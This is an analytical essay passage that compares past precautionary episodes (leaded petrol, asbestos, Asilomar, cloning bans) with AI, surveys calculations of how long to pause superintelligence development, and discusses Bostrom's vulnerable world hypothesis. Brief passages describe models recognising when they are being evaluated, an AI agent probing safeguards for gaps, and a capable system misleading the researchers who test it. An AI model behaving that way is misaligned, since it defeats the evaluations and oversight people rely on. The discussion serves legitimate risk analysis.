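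Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready in 2002 and that regulation itself had slowed the breeding. Because approval applied to one particular genetic insertion at a time, breeders had to cross a single engineered line into local varieties instead of trying many lines at once. This is a fair point, so the late application does not clear the regulators of blame. But it doesn't establish that a good variety would have existed in 2002, and if breeders had needed until 2008, the opposition would not have caused more than half of the decade's loss. The Philippines approved cultivation in 2021 and a court stopped it in 2024, according to *GM golden rice could save a million kids a year* by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against engineered crops.

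### Lead, asbestos and false alarms

Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In 1924, five workers making the compound died at a refinery in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General called a conference in 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that poisoning from exhaust fumes would develop so gradually that the fuel would be in use almost everywhere before anyone noticed. An expert committee studied the fuel for about seven months, found no good reason for a ban and asked for further research. Sales resumed, and for the next forty years industry paid for most of the research.

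The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average level of lead measured in Americans' blood had fallen by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in lead used in petrol. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure, largely from petrol, had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so they had to infer older people's childhood exposure from petrol consumption.

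The delay over asbestos was even longer. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harm from its dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last type in 1999. The cancers typically appear decades after exposure, which made it easy to keep doubting the cause. A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands would have avoided 34,000 victims and €19 billion in costs if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to the cancer mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993. This estimate has the same structure as the Golden Rice one and a similar weakness, because it assumes that the early ban would have worked and ignores harm from whatever builders would have used instead, though here the disease itself is beyond dispute.

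The European Environment Agency reported the Dutch figures in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a history of asbestos and 13 other hazards. A second volume in 2013 added leaded petrol and further cases. The editors wanted to learn why governments had ignored good warnings, so they mostly chose warnings that had turned out to be right. The cases are strong evidence that delay can be disastrous, but they don't show how often new warnings prove correct.

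In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, where governments had supposedly acted against a danger that didn't exist. They judged only four to be false alarms: the swine flu that led the United States to vaccinate about 40 million people in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still arguing about it, and in some, governments had never regulated at all.

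Hansen and Tickner confirmed only four of the 88 false alarms that critics had alleged, but that fraction doesn't measure how often precaution is mistaken. They didn't draw a random sample of regulations, and they didn't count unresolved cases as false alarms, though some may still turn out to be. A warning can also be true and the response still do more harm than good. Radiation is dangerous, for example, but Germany's nuclear phase-out probably led to more deaths.

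### Research that scientists agreed to limit

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

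The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments they judged riskier. The riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made rules based on this approach for the researchers it funded, and private companies followed them voluntarily. When experiments produced no sign of the feared dangers, the NIH relaxed the rules in steps from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed federal approval in advance. By then, diabetics were beginning to use human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

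Asilomar is a good example of controls that ended when they were no longer needed. It helped that the people who wrote the controls wanted to do the experiments and could recognise evidence that they were safe. Soviet biologists attended the meeting, but the agreement didn't reach the secret Soviet weapons programme, which was taking up genetic engineering at about the same time.

Restrictions on human cloning have tightened over time. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and many other countries also banned it. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby in almost thirty years. The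 incentive to clone people is fairly weak, since most cloned embryos fail, few people want a clone, and a country that produced one would gain nothing over its rivals.

Restraint has been harder to maintain with heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo and its descendants. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China then added a specific offence to its criminal law. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly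 allowed it. Since 2015, a budget clause that the US Congress renews each year has stopped the FDA from considering applications. There is still no treaty, and in 2025 three organisations in the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year international moratorium.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Whether any of this history applies to AI depends largely on whether people can reverse the harm, whether small trials reveal it, how much someone gains by ignoring limits that others follow, and whether the technology acts on its own.

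| Technology | Can people reverse the harm? | Do small trials reveal it? | Gain from breaking ranks | Acts on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Partly, over decades | Poorly, since accidents are rare | Moderate | No |
| Medicines | Sales can stop, but injuries remain | Often, except rare or late effects | Large for companies | No |
| Leaded petrol, asbestos | Very slowly | No, the harm takes years | Large for companies | No |
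| Golden Rice | Probably, if farmers stop planting | Mostly | Small | Reproduces |
| Recombinant DNA | Perhaps not after an escape | Mostly, in sealed laboratories | Moderate, large for weapons | Reproduces |
| Cloning, heritable editing | Not for the child | Partly, in animals | Small so far | No |
| Transformative AI | Sometimes not at all | Partly | Very large | Yes |

Some harm from AI is like harm from a bad drug, in that a company can withdraw the product. Extinction and permanent tyranny cannot be undone, and no earlier case includes anything like them. Every study of past caution comes from a society that survived to conduct it. Peltzman's figures are therefore a reasonable warning about slow approval of an AI system that reads X-rays, but they are little help with a system that might escape human control. Vioxx is more useful here because it shows how much a rare mistake can dominate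 a total, even when the mistake is far less severe than extinction.

Asilomar went well mainly because biologists could do the worrying experiments in sealed rooms and learn that the worry was exaggerated. AI companies can also test their models before release, but tests on a small model don't reliably show what a much larger one will be able to do. Models may also behave differently during a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance. Trials may also miss harms to society that develop slowly. A seven-month study could not have detected what leaded petrol would do over fifty years, and a study that short might also miss the effects of people's growing dependence on machines.

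The comparison with Asilomar and cloning is weakest on the incentive to defect. Berg's colleagues gave up some months of interesting work. A leading AI company that stopped would put an investment of many billions of dollars at risk, and a government that stopped might fear for its security. The Soviet weapons programme is a closer precedent than the cloning bans, and it suggests that a voluntary agreement would fail where the stakes were highest. However, a data centre is much harder to hide than the small laboratory He Jiankui needed.

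None of the older technologies could plan. A reactor does not resist being shut down, and an engineered bacterium may spread but does not search for weaknesses in its container. An AI agent pursuing the wrong goal might look for gaps in the safeguards, so a long record of containing passive hazards is weak evidence that people could contain it. Risk-tolerant writers therefore cannot rely on some of their best examples, since most of the technologies that turned out safer than people feared were passive. Risk-averse writers cannot rely much on asbestos either, because its danger was already visible in sick workers, whereas the case for an AI catastrophe still rests mostly on argument.

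The lesson from nuclear power still applies despite these differences, because it concerns what people do when a technology is unavailable. Germany burned more coal without its nuclear plants, and if one country restricted AI, its users might turn to less careful developers abroad. The history of leaded petrol is a reason not to let companies control safety research on their own products. This would apply to AI even if it proved harmless, because the public would have little reason to believe that finding if the developers controlled the research.

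The scientists behind Asilomar paused particular experiments, not all of molecular biology, and they knew what evidence would let them relax the rules. A halt to AI could copy this if researchers specified in advance which dangerous abilities worried them and which test results would reassure them. They can already design tests for some abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. But nobody yet has an agreed test for whether a system more capable than its examiners would remain under human control, and a pause that waited for one could last indefinitely.

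## Calculating how long to wait

If advanced AI would save lives, pausing its development means that some people die whom it would have saved. Several researchers have tried to calculate how long a pause could last before these deaths outweighed the gain in safety. Their answers range from no pause to never building the technology, mostly because they disagree about whose lives to count and how to value them. Nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe or how fast safety research reduces it, so every result depends on assumed numbers.

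Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to calculate how long to wait. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The patients are the people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. The paper deliberately leaves out everyone who might be born later.

### Launching now or never

Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average. Suppose also that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching the system has a probability x of killing everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

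(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The general rule also allows for the quality of life. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch. With a constant yearly chance m, people live 1/m more years on average, so m0 is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and m1 is 1/1,400, or about 0.07 per cent. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Life without superintelligence is then worth q0/m0, and a launch is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. The launch is better if

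x < 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0).

If medicine added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure follows from simple arithmetic if one accepts the 1,400 years, though it sounds reckless. It compares launching now with never launching, which is not the choice most supporters of a pause have in mind.

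### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom therefore adds safety research to the calculation. If research cuts the danger by 10 per cent a year, a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe falls to 45 per cent after one year and 40.5 per cent after two. At first, waiting is clearly worthwhile, because a year's research raises the chance of success by a tenth, from 50 to 55 per cent, while 2.5 per cent of people die. As the danger shrinks, each further year of research removes less of it, but people keep dying at the same rate.

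If r is the continuous rate at which the danger falls (about 0.105 for 10 per cent a year), the best moment to launch is when the remaining danger reaches

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

If progress cuts the danger by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until the chance that everyone dies falls to about 19 per cent, and then accept it. Starting from 50 per cent, that takes about nine years. A higher starting danger means a longer wait, but it doesn't change the danger people should accept.

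Bostrom's formulas give the following delays, in years.

| Assumptions | Danger falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting danger 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Starting danger 50% | 0 | 9 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Starting danger 80% | 14 | 14 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 50%, future discounted at 3% | 29 | 11 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 50%, discounted, later life twice as good | 0 | 7 | 3 | 1.5 |

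Very slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour an early launch. If research removes only 1 per cent of the danger each year, waiting gains so little that people might as well take the risk while they are alive to benefit. If it removes 90 per cent a year, little danger remains after a short wait. Intermediate rates usually lead to the longest delays. But when the danger starts very high, even slow progress can justify waiting for decades, and under the formula, launching is never justified if the danger exceeds 97 per cent and never falls.

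### Discounting and risk aversion

The calculation so far has counted a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 present ones, and the 40 expected years without superintelligence are worth about 18. The highest risk people should accept, if the alternative is never launching, then falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

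Discounting can also change the best delay from zero to 29 years, if the danger starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year. But if life after the launch is twice as good as now, the best choice is again to launch at once, because an impatient person also wants the better life sooner. Bostrom's main result is robust, as he says, when safety progress is fast, but when it is slow the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on assumptions that reasonable people could dispute.

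Risk aversion lengthens the wait. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, even if they were also given $10,000. Bostrom represents this by making each additional year of life worth somewhat less than the one before, at a rate taken from studies in health economics. For a danger that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay increases from about seven years to between eight and nine (with discounting and a doubled quality of life). This risk aversion is mild, since someone who had it would still accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death for a 60 per cent chance of doubling their remaining life. Most people would presumably refuse, and for them the best delay would be longer.

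### Moving fast and pausing late

Safety research may not proceed at a constant rate. Bostrom divides the time before launch into a first phase, when nobody can yet build the system, and a second, when it exists but its owners have not released it widely. In the first phase, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the second begins, they can examine the real system and use its abilities in their research. He expects the second phase to start with a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pace of the first phase, and very little after that.

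Under these assumptions, the best policy is often to pause for some months or a few years once the system exists. Speeding up the first phase can even be worthwhile if it brings the productive part of the second sooner. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, a society that would have had the technology in five years does best to launch it after 1.3 years.

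The advice depends heavily on the burst of rapid progress, for which there is no direct evidence. It seems plausible that researchers would learn more from a working system than from theory, as engineers learn more from a real aircraft than from a drawing. But a system more capable than its examiners might be harder to study than earlier ones, and it might mislead researchers who used it to check itself. Someone who doubts the burst has much less reason to hurry through the first phase. The plan also requires companies to stop just when they would lose the most by stopping, and Bostrom concedes that any leader is now only months ahead.

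The best length for a pause also depends on the ordinary death rate. If near-superintelligent systems spread biological weapons and doubled the death rate, the best pause would be shorter. Effective anti-ageing drugs would make it longer. If everyone could expect age-related decline to slow by 90 per cent within five years, about as many people would die during a 50-year wait as would die during a ten-year wait now. Bostrom thinks such drugs are unlikely soon without superintelligence, but weaker AI might help to develop them, and anyone who expects this has a reason to wait.

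Developers can use safety tests to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's version, the danger when the system first exists is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Each time research has removed another fifth of the danger, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining danger. By the first test, the average danger is 40 per cent. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. The tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems than at distinguishing a 10 per cent danger from a 20 per cent one, but they still let developers launch early when the results are good and wait longer when they are bad.

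These tests are crude, but a dangerous system cannot game them to pass more often than its level of danger implies. Real models can often tell when they are being tested, so a run of passes from them would be weaker evidence of safety.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they may not live to see a later one. Poor and unhappy people should too, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

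The difference between ages is large. Take a person with 8 years left and another with 60, and assume that a 50 per cent danger falls by 10 per cent a year. Bostrom's basic formula tells the first to launch immediately and the second to wait almost 13 years. (A constant yearly death rate is a crude description of any one person, so these figures are only illustrative.)

Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom thinks this would make the best date earlier, because people who will die soon are badly off in an important respect. By his account, people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so giving them extra weight would not favor a later date.

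This looks like gambling with the young for the sake of the old. One reply is that a delay sacrifices the old for the young, so every launch date favours somebody. Bostrom adds that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. These points don't fully answer the complaint, because a 10-year-old who dies in a failed launch loses the chance of a long life, which an 85-year-old who dies during a pause has already had.

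Bostrom considers a view of this kind, that dying before about seventy is bad but living far beyond it is not much better. He admits that this view would make the best delay significantly longer, but he rejects it because the years after seventy seem less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but much weaker evidence that a child should bear a large risk of death for the sake of centuries more life.

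### Counting future generations

Bostrom had earlier made the best-known argument for patience. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he pointed out that an advanced civilisation could support enormous numbers of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay wastes a great many possible lives. He still concluded that utilitarians should maximise safety rather than the speed of technological progress. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose only 1 per cent of that time. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth as much as avoiding that delay.

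The 2003 and 2026 papers are compatible because they consider different groups of people. A century's delay is nearly as bad as extinction to someone who cares only about people now alive, but it hardly matters, if it makes survival more likely, to someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

Even when future generations count, there is a limit to how long it makes sense to wait, since another catastrophe could destroy civilisation in the meantime. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, estimated this limit in a March 2026 essay written in a personal capacity. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so the background risk for individuals is 0.75 per cent a year. For civilisation, Carlsmith assumes a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe over a century from causes other than AI, or about 0.1 per cent a year. Waiting is worthwhile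 as long as the danger from AI falls each year by more than the background risk, so a yearly fall of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point would be enough. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day supports this, since it comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the population. The higher rate comes from turning an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, as if a child were as likely to die this year as a great-grandparent. Over nine years, 20 per cent of the people now alive would die at the higher rate, compared with under 7 per cent at the lower one.

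Putting Carlsmith's rates into Bostrom's basic formula shows how much the delay depends on this. The delays are in years and are calculated on the assumption that the danger from AI starts at 50 per cent. For the last row, a successful launch is also assumed to end all other existential risk.

| Whose survival counts | Background risk a year | AI danger falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
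|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Living people, Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| Civilisation | 0.1% | 170 | 38 | 8 |

For living people, the right answer probably lies between the first two rows. The lower rate fits the next few years, but today's population will die faster as it ages. If the danger falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 19 per cent on Bostrom's rate, or 6 per cent on Carlsmith's. If only the survival of civilisation counts, it is best to wait until the danger is below 1 per cent.

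Carlsmith thinks a pause could still last too long. If the danger from AI were already 1 per cent or less, or research had stopped reducing it, further delay might do more harm than good. Waiting for a formal proof of safety could expose civilisation to other threats for too long. Those threats could grow during a pause, for instance if weaker AI made engineered pandemics easier to cause. The calculation also assumes that the world can start and end a pause sensibly, which Carlsmith doubts.

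### Growth against extinction

Economists have also asked how much risk of extinction people should accept to become richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for each year that people use it, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Judging by what Americans pay to avoid danger, a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, or six times their yearly consumption. The expected loss from an extra year of AI is therefore 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of one year's, while the gain is 10 per cent. On these assumptions, people should continue until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

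How long people should continue depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. If each doubling of income brings the same benefit (logarithmic utility), they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but running a one in three risk of extinction. If the value of extra money falls faster, at a rate many economists find more realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start under either assumption. Jones acknowledges that the two yearly risks are made up.

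In a second version, the risk comes all at once when people adopt AI. If the value of extra money falls at the faster rate, they should accept a risk of at most about 5 per cent for 10 per cent growth, and only 7 per cent for infinite wealth. But if AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the limit rises from 5 to 29 per cent, because longer life directly offsets a risk of death, while extra money matters less and less to people who are already comfortable. So in both Jones's model and Bostrom's, the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on medicine.

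Jones also finds that giving future people more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes them richer, but can raise it above 90 per cent if AI also makes them live longer. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. The results differ because people in Jones's model must accept AI now or never have it, so refusing it shortens the lives of every later generation. If they could wait for a safer system, later generations would still get the longer lives. Jones notes that he leaves out safety research and the option of delay. Houlden's 2024 extension adds both, and after a correction in August 2025 some of its results favour a pause.

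*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a far more cautious conclusion. It models a planner who acts for a representative person and chooses whether to develop AI that would take over the economy. In the main case, such AI raises growth from 1.75 per cent to 30 per cent a year, but the planner should still refuse it unless the chance of immediate extinction is below about one in 100,000. If the danger instead grows steadily as people get richer, the planner should never build it. But with logarithmic utility, the acceptable immediate risk rises to 45 per cent.

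The one in 100,000 figure is probably far too low. Jones uses the same degree of risk aversion and gets about 5 per cent, so risk aversion cannot explain the gap. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. People would then already be so close to the greatest possible well-being that growth could add almost nothing. A year of life would also be worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones uses a figure of six times, based on American data. Growiec and Prettner's call for more spending on safety does not depend on the one in 100,000 figure, though. Even with logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction.

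### Objections to the calculations

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has long admired Bostrom's work, but he was appalled by the 2026 paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he first objects that it counts only people now alive. He calls the sentence announcing this limit a "deniability clause" because, he argues, it lets Bostrom answer charges of recklessness by saying that his recommendations are only the outcome of calculations from one point of view. The thought that policymakers might get hold of the paper gives Häggström nightmares. He also objects that it never mentions consent.

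Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. It is also normal in philosophy to work out what one view implies without accepting it. But Bostrom also offers a practical upshot, and in the abstract he describes what building superintelligence "is" like without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. So Häggström has a fair point about the paper's presentation.

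His second, more fundamental objection is that the paper measures what would be good for people by the length and quality of their lives, not by what they want. Häggström expects that ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. Many of them also want humanity to continue after they die. People do spend far more on themselves than on distant generations, and a defender of the paper could reply that their actions therefore contradict what they say. But spending little on future people is quite different from being willing to risk their never existing.

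The calculations also treat a risk to everyone as a sum of risks to individuals. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the chance of catastrophe to be read as the expected share of the population that dies. His rule would therefore permit a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people if the other 4 per cent lived for 1,400 years. Jones makes the same assumption but acknowledges that many people see a difference between a tenth of the population dying and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. He says that allowing for that difference could lead to more cautious limits.

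### Where freedom would enter

None of these models counts freedom separately. In the economic models, well-being depends on consumption and survival, so a rich subject of a dictatorship counts the same as an equally rich citizen of a democracy. In Bostrom's model, freedom could matter only as part of the quality of life, where it has very little effect on the result. Suppose a successful launch led to a tyranny under which people lived for 1,400 years, with lives only a tenth as good as they are now. Under the first rule, launching would still be justified at any risk of extinction below 71 per cent.

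The freedom people lose during a pause has even less effect. Suppose the controls needed to enforce the pause made everyone's life 10 per cent worse until the launch. In the basic model, this would shorten the best delay of nine years by about ten days, because the years before the launch are few compared with the 1,400 that might follow.

Lasting tyranny would matter much more if the models counted it as an existential catastrophe. Any yearly chance that the controls led to lasting tyranny would then add to the background risk. If that chance were 0.5 per cent a year, roughly the 5 per cent a decade in the earlier invented example, the total background risk to civilisation would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year. If the danger from AI started at 50 per cent and fell by 10 per cent a year, the best delay would then drop from 38 years to 21. A chance that the AI's owners became tyrants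 would lengthen the best delay, but only if waiting made that outcome less likely.

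## The argument that some inventions make present liberties unsafe

The calculations of how long to wait mostly treat background risk as constant. But new inventions could raise it, perhaps so much that a society with today's liberties could not survive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks how a world facing such inventions could protect itself, and answers in part that it might have to watch everyone all the time. People disagree about whether he recommends this.

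### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. Balls cannot go back in the urn because people cannot un-invent a technology.

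Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in reality a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the alternative history, secrecy would fail because students would soon rediscover the method, and no government could confiscate all the glass and metal in a country. In Bostrom's optimistic version, police raid homes, pay informants and perhaps execute people on the spot for having banned materials, and many cities are destroyed anyway.

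The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to commit acts that almost everyone condemns.
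- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than twice that of both world wars and the 1918 flu combined, but far short of extinction. He set the threshold below extinction because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

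### Four kinds of vulnerability and four remedies

Bostrom classifies vulnerabilities by why the damage happens.

| Bostrom's label | What goes wrong | Example | What might stabilise the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops attackers before they act, in every country |
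| Type 2a | A few powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Strong global governance |
| Type 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage | A climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people overlook | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution from everyone able to run the experiment |

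Physicists consider the strange-matter disaster extremely unlikely, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not add to the explosion.

A race to build superintelligence could be an example of Type 2a. Bostrom notes that a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Surveillance of ordinary citizens would do little to prevent this and could even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

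In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. One is to restrict technology, but ending all invention would mean permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. It makes more sense to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This can gain time, but it isn't enough if destruction remains easier than protection.

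Another response is to change people's motives. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. It might take one person or a million, and each power of ten in between may be about equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten (log₁₀ 2). That removes about 5 per cent of the risk (0.3/6) if the uncertainty covers six powers of ten, and 10 per cent (0.3/3) if it covers three.

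The other two remedies are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Bostrom thinks together they could stabilise most vulnerabilities, so research could continue safely.

### A camera around every neck

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could be watched at any moment. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, which Bostrom gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and software and human overseers check the officers for abuse.

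Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8 billion people that comes to $1.1 trillion a year. He supposes that technology might bring the price down to $140, but doesn't base that figure on a design. He also thinks the monitoring system could save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

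He names several risks. The system could protect despots from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who thought everything they said was on record might become cautious and bland. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology took hold in it, people might be unable to try an alternative. In a footnote he adds that rulers with an AI police force and robot workers could kill much of their own population without fear of revolt or economic collapse, though he thinks they would often have less reason to.

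The system would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to consent before the system could operate. He also suggests that starting a careful project in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by preventing a hasty one during a crisis. That is possible, but frightened officials might remove the safeguards from the system they inherited.

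### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Critics who read Bostrom's paper as a call for mass surveillance can point to its opening list of policy implications, which says that a general capacity to deal with inventions that let many people cause mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Defenders answer that Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true and does not judge the overall balance of arguments.

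Both quote Bostrom accurately. He claims only that nobody should be confident that the urn contains no black ball. If it does contain a Type 1 black ball, he argues, general protection requires close monitoring of everyone. He thinks this gives people a reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance now, and that the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. But he calls the reason *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, and he says almost nothing about how much those considerations weigh. So he thinks everyone should be somewhat more favourable to surveillance than before, but not necessarily in favour of it.

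Part of his conclusion is true by definition. A technology is a black ball only if it would devastate a world without strong policing and governance, so a plague that good vaccines could contain would not count. Whether any real technology fits that definition is a factual question, and a story about glass and batteries doesn't help answer it. The hypothesis also sets no date, so it could be true because of an invention three centuries away, which would be a poor reason to put cameras on people now.

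### Better motives and the freedom to fall

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral motives are inadequate for dealing with the dangers science has created. According to BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?*, they doubt that liberal democracy will cope with climate change and war, and they want research into biomedical means of moral enhancement, such as drugs that strengthen sympathy.

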